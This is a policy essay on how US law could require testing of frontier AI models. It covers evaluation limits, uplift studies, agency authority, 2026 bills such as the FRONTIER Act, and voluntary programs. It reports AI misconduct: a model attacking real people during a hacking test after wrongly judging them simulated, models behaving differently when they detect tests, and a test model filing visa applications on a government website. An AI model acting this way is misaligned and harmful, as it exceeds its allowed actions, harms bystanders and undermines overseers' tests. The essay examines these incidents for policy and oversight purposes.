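A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can also be dangerous. During a British hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models and advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model seems to think nothing is real.

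The advice is sound for researchers, but it would be difficult to apply in a law with a pass mark. Developers could argue that a failing model had detected the test and would never behave that way with customers, but they would have no reason to question a pass on the same grounds.

### Measuring how much a model helps

For biological and chemical weapons, uplift is the measure closest to the harm. NIST published draft guidance on it in November 2026 as SP 2400-801.

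In a typical study, researchers recruit people like the attackers they worry about, perhaps novices with some scientific education, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group uses the AI model, while the control group has only the resources it would have had anyway, such as a search engine. Both attempt the same harmless task that needs the skills required for the dangerous one, and graders score the results without knowing who used the model. Random assignment makes it likely that a large difference between the groups comes from the model.

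The choice of control group can decide the result. A new model may look dangerous compared with a search engine but offer almost no more help than a free model that anyone could download last year. Both comparisons are legitimate. A law that limits uplift would have to specify which one counts, and that choice is partly political because it determines whether a developer is held responsible for help that people could get elsewhere.

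These studies also need many participants. If 5 percent of the control group succeeds and the model doubles the rate to 10 percent, researchers need more than 400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the model raises the rate to 30 percent, fewer than 50 in each group are enough. A small study that finds no uplift may have missed a doubling of the success rate. Researchers also often withhold details that could help an attacker, so outsiders may be unable to judge a study's quality.

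Results also go out of date quickly. A laboratory trial in 2025 found that AI models did not help novices with practical virology. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can learn from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts and found another cause, that the models had often given incorrect advice. A 2026 model gave the correct advice where one from mid-2025 had recommended the wrong materials and method. If a law had treated the 2025 trial as a certificate of safety, that certificate would soon have covered models very different from those in the trial.

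Requiring a full laboratory study for every model would either delay releases for months or produce results after the model was on sale. A regulator could instead use quick written tests of a model's advice, and occasionally run a laboratory study to check whether better advice leads to more success.

### Duties the science can support now

A duty to give testers access to a model doesn't depend on an accurate test. A company complies by letting testers use the model on the agreed terms, whatever they find. A duty to undergo testing is similar, as long as the law lets testers change their methods and attaches no automatic penalty to a score.

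Requiring companies to report incidents needs even less measurement. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents, including notifying the government after an incident. It defines a "control incident" to cover significant actions that nobody told an agent to take and that get around its operator's limits. Congress could make notification compulsory without deciding how many incidents are too many. People would argue over what counts as "significant", and Khan's example of the cyber-incident law shows how long such arguments can last. But filing an unnecessary report costs a company far less than having a model wrongly blocked.

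A legal duty to test models has to allow for interruptions to testing. After the July incident, the British institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and it resumed most evaluations only around the start of October. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the institute's responses as tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a reassessment of test design. If the American institute had to pause testing in the same way under OpenAI's proposed law, developers might be able to release untested models as each deadline passed.

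The amount of legal weight a test can bear varies with the risk:

| Risk | What a test can establish | What a law could require now | What would be premature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | That a model can break into a particular network | Testing before release, and stronger security once a model succeeds | Clearing a model because it failed to break in |
| Biological and chemical weapons | How good a model's advice is and, more slowly, how much it helps people | Access for cleared testers, and disclosure of uplift studies to the government | A numerical limit on uplift |
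| Weak safeguards | That a particular technique defeats them | Testing, and repair of any weakness that testers find | A certificate that nobody can defeat them |
| Loss of control | That a model misbehaved in a particular situation | Reports of incidents in training, testing and use | A maximum failure rate |

In tests for hacking ability and weak safeguards, a law could reasonably impose requirements after a bad result without treating a good result as proof of safety. If a model breaks into a well-defended network, testers can demonstrate this to a judge without knowing how often it would succeed. The developer might then have to protect the model's parameters better or restrict who can use it. If the model doesn't break in, the developer could sell it, but the government would not vouch for it. Developers would dislike a system in which results could count against them but never clear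 them, though it would avoid the false reassurance of a government certificate.

### The case for using imperfect tests

Supporters of binding standards can fairly reply that other regulators did not wait for perfect tests. NHTSA set limits on crash forces years before Kahane could compare them with real deaths, and the limits turned out to be sensible. *Chrysler* is also less of an obstacle than it first appears, because the judges left most of the rule in place, including the demand for technology still in development, and NHTSA had new dummy specifications the following year. An AI regulator could similarly specify the prompts, tools and number of trials for a hacking test, and would then have a reasonable chance of defending it in court.

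Products that behave differently under test also predate AI. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Regulators kept the emissions limits and did more of their testing on the road.

The equivalent for AI is to compare test results with behavior in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Developers already collect much of the data this requires. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing, alongside fixed tests. A law could give government testers or licensed private auditors access to this data, and they would learn more about loss of control from it than from another thousand trials that the model recognizes as tests.

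The comparison with cars has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that cheated, so investigators could find it and the company could remove it. Evaluation awareness can appear in an AI model during training without anyone programming it, and developers don't yet have a reliable way to remove it. The case for using imperfect tests is therefore fairly strong for hacking, where success is easy to verify, and much weaker for loss of control.

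Congress could still let officials block a model that they believed was likely to escape control, as Amodei proposes. The officials would weigh incident reports, test results and the developer's own records, as a court weighs conflicting evidence. A law that openly gave them this discretion, subject to appeal, would be easier to defend than one that set a precise failure rate, because nobody can measure that rate and officials would still be relying on their judgment.

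## Why the institute needs a statute before it can compel anyone

Only Congress can give officials the power to block a dangerous model and give companies a right of appeal. An American agency has only the powers Congress has granted it, and no law lets the institute demand a model, a document or an answer. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), where it called agencies "creatures of statute". The workplace safety agency, OSHA, had ordered employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested every week. A statute let OSHA issue emergency rules about workplace dangers, but the Court blocked the order because it thought the statute did not cover a general threat to public health. The institute would have a weaker case than OSHA did, because it has no similar statute to rely on.

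### What Congress has let NIST do

The institute works under the laws that govern its parent agency, NIST. The main one for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which directs NIST to do research, support technical standards and produce a "voluntary risk management framework". NIST can therefore invite a company to share a model, test it and publish guidance based on the results. NIST also writes computer security standards that are compulsory, but only for federal agencies.

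Congress has given NIST stronger powers before, in a different field. In 2002, after the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress passed a law that lets NIST send teams to investigate building failures. The teams can enter the site, take samples and issue subpoenas. NIST used this law to study the 2021 collapse of the Champlain Towers South apartment building in Florida. NIST still can't make a city or a builder follow its recommendations.

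That law would be a fairly modest model for an AI statute. With similar powers, the institute could have demanded the records of the July 2026 break-ins, which Representative Casar and his colleagues had to request by letter. Such a statute wouldn't require anyone to set a limit on acceptable danger.

### Older laws that might do the job

Officials who want to compel testing without a new law need an existing one that gives them the power to do so. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry toward military needs, has come closest. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act's information-gathering powers to require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. But the companies ran these tests themselves and did not have to give the government their models.

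In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A company that willfully refuses a demand for information under the act can be fined at most $10,000, although a conviction can also bring up to a year in prison. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

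Export law is more forceful. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner in the United States, and it could ask for test results before granting one. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licenses to export the parameters of the most capable closed models, but the next administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. The June 2026 ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 looked much like an export control. But a developer that served only Americans would need no export license, and the rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download.

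The president's power to block transactions under a 1977 law also requires a declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it is a poor fit for an American company's model running on American computers. Courts have been reading the law narrowly, and in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that it did not authorize tariffs.

The history of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, shows how much a specific statute can add to the government's power. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump from restricting the app under the emergency law, partly because Congress had excluded "informational materials" from it. In 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it.

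A government agency needs no new authority to refuse to buy a model that nobody has tested. But using contracts to control what a company does with its other customers is harder. Three federal appeals courts ruled against President Biden when he tried to require government contractors to have their employees vaccinated.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions, as it did in 2025 when it questioned seven companies about companion chatbots. Its settlements with companies that deceive consumers often require an outside assessment every two years for up to 20 years, which comes close to mandatory evaluation for the company that signs. But the FTC first has to accuse the company of breaking the law, usually after customers have been harmed. Requiring every frontier developer to submit its next model for testing would be a very different use of its power.

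Each of these laws gives its powers to someone other than the institute. The export office is in the same department as the institute, so a commerce secretary could ask the institute to test a model and then act on the result under export law. The institute would be an adviser, as it would be if it helped the FTC or the Pentagon.

### How a court would read them

If the Commerce Department decided that its power to collect information under the Defense Production Act also let it test every frontier model before release, a developer would sue. Recent Supreme Court decisions would help the developer's case.

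Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Two years earlier, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court had said that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to make decisions of great economic and political importance. Choosing which AI models Americans can buy would almost certainly count as one. A demand for documents would have a better chance in court than a testing requirement, which would have a better chance than a ban.

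The Court has not stopped Congress from granting such powers explicitly, but its ruling in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) affects how a new law should handle fines. It held that the securities regulator could not impose penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because the accused had a right to a jury. A testing law would therefore be safer if the government had to sue in an ordinary court to collect its fines.

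### Licensing without a licensing law

In 2026 the government controlled who could use the most capable models despite the weakness of these older laws. It banned foreigners from Claude Fable 5 in June, and by mid-July it was approving the lists of companies that got early access to new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, calls this de facto licensing: companies behave as if they needed a license, although no statute requires one and the June executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing.

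The government went further on October 9, when the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that all AI companies must disclose and fix incidents like the one Anthropic had reported to the State Department the day before. Anthropic had told the department that one of its test models had filed visa applications through a public form on the department's website, 19 in August and one in May. The department had processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any of its systems. Aydogan (2026), relaying Axios' reporting in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, writes that the force described disclosure and repair as a national security obligation and not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more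 power over AI companies.

The government can't create a legal duty just by calling it a matter of national security. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War because he feared that a strike would cut off weapons production. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court made him give them back because no statute had authorized the seizure. The government seeks much less in the October directive, and some older law may support part of it. But a company that didn't report an incident would apparently break no rule that the directive itself created. A company that reported an incident and lied about it could be in more trouble, because lying to federal officials is a crime.

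### Why companies complied anyway

The directive can't explain Anthropic's disclosure, because the company had gone to the State Department a day earlier. It published its own report on several incidents on the day of the directive. Anthropic also wants a law requiring companies to disclose serious incidents, so its behavior is poor evidence of what a reluctant company would do.

Other companies probably went along for several reasons. The June ban had shown that the government could keep a developer's best model from many of its customers for weeks, and a lawsuit might have outlasted the ban. The government also buys AI systems, issues export licenses and decides which firms to investigate, and reporting an incident is a small burden compared with a dispute over any of these. The companies were also asking Congress and the White House for favorable rules, and an open refusal would have made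 a bad impression.

Of these explanations, I find fear of retaliation the most convincing for the release decisions, where obeying was expensive. Companies may have filed incident reports simply because doing so cost little. The threat of retaliation works best on companies that need something from the government. A developer with no federal contracts and few foreign customers would have less to lose by refusing, as would one that expected a friendlier administration in a year or two.

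### What a statute would add

Supporters of the present arrangement can fairly say that it got results within weeks, when Congress had passed nothing. It was fast partly because it left out most of what companies and the public would expect from a licensing system.

Because the framework is still secret, Conner notes, outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers can't design a model to meet criteria they haven't seen. If officials approve one company's model and hold back a rival's, outsiders can't check whether the decision was based on differences between the models or on the companies' relations with the White House.

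Appeals are difficult too. Federal courts usually review an agency's decision only when it is final and has legal consequences. If an official calls a company and suggests that it wait a month, there may be no decision to review, even if the company clearly understands what will happen if it refuses. Export decisions are formal enough to review, but Congress exempted them from most ordinary court review.

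The voluntary arrangement may not last. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement without Congress, and a later president could drop the October directive as easily. A president can't repeal a statute, but he can decline to enforce it, as Trump did when he repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law after the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A testing law would be more durable if state officials or private citizens could also go to court to enforce it.

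To replace all this, Congress would have to settle at least seven things:

1. Which developers and models the law covers, and who can change the definition as the technology changes.
2. What a developer has to hand over, including versions without safeguards, models in internal use and answers from its engineers.
3. Who does the testing, who pays for it, and what happens if the testers miss a deadline.
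4. The penalty for refusing, which has to be large enough to matter to companies that spend billions of dollars on a model.
5. Who decides what follows from a bad result, and how sure that person has to be.
6. How a company can see the evidence against it, answer it and go to court.
7. What Congress and the public get to read, and how testers protect trade secrets and dangerous information.

The first four are enough for a law that compels testing. If Congress also wants to control releases, it needs the fifth, and the sixth becomes much more important.

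### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, has the most detailed provisions on blocking models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without real human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

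An order would go through these stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary judgment and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, has to share all the information behind the order, and has to show that the evidence supports it.
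3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary has to issue a final order with written reasons before then.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

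A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to 10 years. The attorney general would have to sue to collect the penalty, which fits the *Jarkesy* decision. The secretary would also have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders with sensitive parts removed.

This is a great improvement on a telephone call from the White House, but it has gaps. Except on constitutional claims, a developer could not sue until the secretary issued a final order, which could take more than six weeks. The secretary also has to apply published test methods only "if" the department has published any. A secretary who never published any could block a model without a standard test, and the criteria would be as obscure as they are now. The court would review the secretary's reasons, but judges tend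 to be reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

One clause, which bears directly on de facto licensing, would make these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other attempt would be unenforceable, and a company could sue over it. The clause would end some of the improvised pressure of 2026, but perhaps less than it seems to, because officials could still give another reason for a restriction, such as foreign espionage, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real one. The clause could also weaken the government in a crisis if the new procedure were too slow. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes a related complaint that Anthropic's own draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous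 release than it is today.

The FRONTIER Act would let the developer decide whether to release a model, except in an emergency. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to having companies with strong reasons to release a risky model weigh its benefits against its dangers, but credited the bill for letting the government halt a deployment.

### The testers in the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill, private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, called independent verification organizations, would do the routine checking. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The auditor would have access to the company's records, staff and systems and would report at least every six months, including on models the company used only internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours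 to refer the matter to the secretary.

This duty to hire an auditor depends on capacity, much as the compulsory evaluation in OpenAI's proposal does. It would start up to a year after the department first licensed an auditor with room for a client, and would never start if no auditor qualified. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so even if it licensed an auditor the day it finished, the deadline for hiring one could be about 18 months after the law passed.

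The bill's coverage is also rigid. It uses the same threshold as S. 2938, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and officials could raise but not lower it. The sponsors seem to have wanted a limited regulator, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

The July text gives all of this work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and does not mention the institute. The under secretary might well rely on the institute's staff, but the bill would not require it.

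### Seven versions of a testing law

Congress has had a wide range of proposals before it in 2026. One of them, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated as a draft in June, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish their procedures for assessing catastrophic risk. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the institute, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the main duties would expire after three years.

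Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, Targeted News Service reported. Obernolte has not formally joined this version. Two stronger proposals followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE the only one of the three with support from both parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

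| Proposal | Who tests | What binds the developer | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | The institute, on models that developers volunteer | Nothing | Nobody |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department | Joining the program and supplying code, data and weights on request | Nobody on the basis of test results, but a developer that refuses to take part can't release |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Developers, using procedures they publish | Publishing those procedures and a report on each new model, and reporting incidents | No routine approval; urgent cases go to the attorney general |
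| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department | A published safety plan, incident reports and, for the largest companies, continuing assessment | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | Private auditors | An evaluation regime, but no binding federal safety standards | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | The commerce secretary |
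| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | A license for each advanced model | The regulator, by withholding approval |

The proposals are strict about different things, so they are hard to rank from weak to strong. S. 2938 has demanding access requirements but sets no pass mark, although Biometric Update described its scheme as "pre-market approvals". MONITOR is the strictest about release, since every advanced model would need permission, but private auditors would do the evaluating. Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR as a formal version of what the administration already does. If so, its main contribution might be the public criteria and right of appeal that the present system lacks, provided they are well drafted.

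A law that makes testing compulsory would not necessarily give the institute any power. S. 2938 would assign testing to another department, and the July FRONTIER Act would assign most of it to private firms. The SAFE draft would give the institute the most power, allowing it to limit how fast a company's models improve and to require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the institute could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

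The SAFE draft would also have the government test models before a company uses them internally, which addresses the complaint that voluntary testing never reaches the models that matter most. Its weakness is that, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. During that time, the secretary could stop a model, but the institute would probably still need the developer's permission to test it.

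## Do voluntary programs weaken the demand for binding rules?

Until Congress passes a testing law, the institute can examine unreleased models only by agreement, and some people who want a mandate worry that the agreements make such a law less likely. A voluntary program could weaken the demand for binding rules in four ways:

- The public may worry less because someone already seems to be handling the problem.
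- Companies can cite the program when they lobby against a bill.
- The agency in charge may come to depend on good relations with the companies and stop asking for stronger powers.
- Congress may override stricter state laws to make room for a federal scheme.

Most of the research on the first three concerns pollution. The last is a matter of what the AI bills of 2026 would do.

### Doing just enough

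*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models the problem as a game in three stages. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for a stricter law, which takes time and money. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result. Companies that look ahead will cut just enough pollution to make the campaign not worthwhile.

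Lyon and Maxwell (2004) use a simple model in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*. Suppose a bill would require companies to cut pollution by *M*, they have already cut it by *V*, and the bill has a chance *p* of passing if an environmental group campaigns for it. The group can expect to gain *p*(*M* − *V*) from campaigning. If the campaign costs *k*, the smallest voluntary cut that keeps the group from campaigning is *V* = *M* − *k*/*p*.

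In this model the companies' costs rise with the square of the cut. Suppose the law would require a 50 percent cut, and the group values a cut of 5 percentage points at what a campaign would cost it. The costs below are in arbitrary units.

| Chance that the bill passes | Cut that keeps the group out | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of making no cut | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
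| 10 percent | None | 0 | 0, because the group won't campaign | Nothing |
| 15 percent | 16.7 percent | 278 | 375 | Cut by 16.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 percent | 1,600 | 1,250 | Nothing, and take their chances with the bill |
| 90 percent | 44.4 percent | 1,975 | 2,250 | Cut by 44.4 percent |

In the last row, the companies stop 5.6 points short of what the law would require. The group accepts this because the shortfall leaves it no worse off than a campaign that might fail. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that, under their main assumptions, heading off a law in this way leaves both companies and consumers better off than a political fight would. Consumers can still campaign, so if they don't, they must prefer the companies' offer.

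That defense of voluntary programs is serious, but its assumptions fit AI testing badly. In the model, companies can't reverse their pollution cuts, whereas an AI developer can leave a testing agreement. Consumers in the model also know how much the companies have cut. If they wrongly believed pollution had fallen by 44 percent, they might stay out of politics and get very little in return. The public can't judge what AI companies have offered under the August framework, because the administration has kept it secret.

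Testing also differs from cutting pollution in that it mainly produces information. Since 1987 a federal law has made American factories report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. In the model, published data make a campaign easier to organize, so companies have to do more to prevent one. Releases did fall after 1987, by 38 to 51 percent for different classes of chemicals, but there are no comparable earlier data to show how much publication contributed.

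Published AI test results could help campaigners in the same way. Secret tests can reassure people that the government is watching without giving campaigners any results to use. The halt on the institute's model reports therefore makes entrenchment more likely.

### A credible threat

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, study bargaining between a regulator and polluters when a law may follow if the talks fail. In the working paper behind that article, they found that a regulator and a single company can always reach an agreement that benefits both. The agreement generally cuts more pollution when legislation is more likely. With several companies, each has reason to let the others make the effort needed to avoid legislation, and this can prevent any agreement.

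The table shows one exception, which is that companies do less when the bill has a 50 percent chance of passing than when it has a 15 percent chance. At 50 percent, getting the campaign to drop the bill would take much more from them, and the law is still far from certain. Their low effort doesn't mean that advocates are losing, since advocates have an even chance of getting the whole law.

Companies can also influence the threat of legislation. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models a polluter that can lobby the legislature, and finds that a voluntary agreement then never reaches the best level for society. In Baron (2014), *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, a company facing only the threat of legislation regulates itself just enough to keep a gridlocked legislature from acting. If a president is likely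 to veto an AI law, companies can prevent legislation with little self-regulation. By this reasoning, the prospect of a veto weakens voluntary testing and also makes a mandate less likely.

Some evidence supports the idea that companies make more effort when they face a threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues compared American states from 1987 to 1992 and found lower toxic releases per dollar of industrial output where more people belonged to two large conservation groups. They treat higher membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. They adjusted for income, population and other factors, but states with many environmentalists may also have more managers and customers who dislike pollution, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole difference.

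### The 33/50 program

Under its 33/50 program, the EPA asked companies in February 1991 to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Participants got good publicity and some technical help. Companies faced no penalty for declining to join or for missing the targets, which makes the program a fairly close parallel to the AI testing agreements.

Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals that factories had to report fell by 22 percent. The gap of 20 percentage points probably overstates the program's effect, because the 17 chemicals included carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which damage the ozone layer. Congress had passed a law in 1990 ordering companies to phase them out. The EPA also measured progress from 1988, so cuts that companies had made before the program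 existed counted toward its targets. Critics accused the agency of overstating its results, and economists have disagreed about how much of the decline the program caused.

It is even harder to say whether 33/50 took the place of a rule. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies may have seen the program as a sign that federal regulation of these chemicals was becoming more likely. If so, companies cut their releases because they expected compulsion to follow. AI developers could read the institute's agreements the same way, but the administration's promises to rely on self-policing give them little reason to.

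### Experiments on public support

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used experiments to test whether companies' voluntary environmental programs affect how much regulation voters, environmental activists and government officials seek. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

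Officials matter most for the AI debate because legislators and their staff know about the testing agreements, while a voter may never have heard of them. Companies can also remind officials that the agreements exist.

Larger effects appeared in six experiments that offered people a mild policy alongside a costly one. In the third, 802 participants considered a carbon tax whose description stressed that it would make necessities more expensive. Support for the tax was 45 percent when it was the only policy on offer, but 26 percent when participants could also choose to enroll households in a renewable electricity plan by default, with the option to opt out. Participants could choose both policies. Adding an unrelated retirement savings policy had no such effect, so people were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

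The drop was sometimes smaller. It was 15 points in the first experiment, with 201 people, and about 8 points in a follow-up with 800, too small a difference to rule out chance with confidence. The drop also appeared among experts. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76 percent supported the carbon tax when the researchers asked about it first, compared with 59 percent when they asked about the electricity plan first. More than half of these graduates had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

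When participants first learned about the mild policy, 60 percent went on to support the tax. When the researchers added that the mild policy would do little about total emissions, support rose to 72 percent. People seem to have been less willing to support the tax partly because they expected too much of the mild policy. An institute would probably weaken support for a mandate less if it plainly described the limits of its tests, including which companies and models they missed.

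Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, are the main reason to doubt that these effects are large outside the laboratory. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the American population, using real companies and real proposals:

- **Coca-Cola.** Some participants read about the company's pledges on plastic waste. The pledges made no statistically significant difference to support for laws requiring deposits on bottles. They improved Coca-Cola's reputation, but they didn't make the company better at persuading people for or against such a law.
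- **Walmart.** Participants read about the company's efforts to limit insecticides that harm bees. The researchers designed this experiment to make opinions as easy to move as possible. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

Kim and colleagues also tried to replicate Malhotra and colleagues' earlier finding about industry-wide efforts. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, and the drop was only marginally significant.

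Their explanation is that voluntary efforts affect support for a law in two opposing ways. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support for a law. These readers also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support.

The carbon experiments are probably closer to AI testing, because they offered people a mild government policy in place of a costly one, while the Coca-Cola and Walmart studies described the companies' own efforts. Together, the studies show that a voluntary program can reduce support for a law, and that the reduction is small in some realistic cases. But they all measured what people said shortly after reading a description, and none measured whether a legislature dropped a bill.

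### The agency and its partners

An agency can weaken the demand for rules without changing public opinion. Thomas Lyon, who helped develop the models above, argues in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that American agencies usually create voluntary programs when they can't get the power to compel companies. The programs also guarantee agency staff continuing work collecting data and advising companies.

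President Clinton's climate policy followed this course. His administration proposed an energy tax in early 1993 and dropped it by June amid strong opposition. Later that year it produced a plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programs. The voluntary programs did not defeat the tax, because it had already failed.

Lyon sees a danger earlier, while legislators are still considering the bill. If companies expect a friendly voluntary program to follow the bill's defeat, they have more to gain by fighting the bill. A standing offer of voluntary AI testing could encourage developers to oppose a mandate for the same reason, even if the public doesn't know about the offer.

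Regulators can also reward participants with lighter supervision. Members of the EPA's Performance Track program, for example, could report less often and get more flexible air pollution permits. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast this with the earlier 33/50 program, which the EPA promised would be "enforcement neutral", meaning that joining or staying out would not affect how closely it scrutinized a company. Lighter supervision attracts companies, but it also gives an agency a reason to protect its partners' reputations, since an accident at a favored company would embarrass the agency too.

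The AI institute has no supervision to relax, but it needs developers' goodwill to get models with the safeguards off. A director who campaigned for compulsory testing might put that access at risk. No public evidence shows that the institute's staff have argued against a mandate, and the FDA's history shows that officials often want more power. But the FDA already had a law to enforce when it asked for a stronger one, and it didn't need drug companies' permission to do its work.

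### Preemption in the June draft

Preemption removes binding rules directly, while the other mechanisms depend on how people react. The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. "Development" covered whatever a company does before it deploys a model. DLA Piper noted that states could still have regulated how people use AI and that general laws would have continued to apply.

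The draft would have displaced state law explicitly to let the federal government "establish testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks". It also incorporated S. 3952, the bill that would put the institute's voluntary testing into statute. Congress would thus have suspended binding state rules partly to make room for federal testing that developers could decline.

However, the draft also included binding rules. Besides its disclosure duties, it would have required large developers to hire independent verification organizations, licensed by the institute's director, to audit them twice a year. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards. Since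 the federal duties borrowed heavily from those state laws, the states would have lost less than the word "preemption" suggests.

States would have lost the ability to go further. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained to Roll Call that the bill would turn the present floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. That objection is strongest for a technology whose risks change within months. A state that learned of a new danger from a federal test could not have required developers to address it before release.

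The three-year limit offers some protection, because the main federal duties would have ended at about the same time as the preemption. If Congress did nothing, the states could regulate again. But Congress could renew the preemption and let the duties lapse, and companies would have good reason to ask for that.

### Anthropic's October draft

On October 16, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would require outside evaluation, so it isn't a voluntary scheme either, but it is relevant here because a weak law can become entrenched even more firmly than a voluntary program.

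Evaluators would certify themselves under the draft, without needing a license or having to meet federal standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as Hashim reported. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

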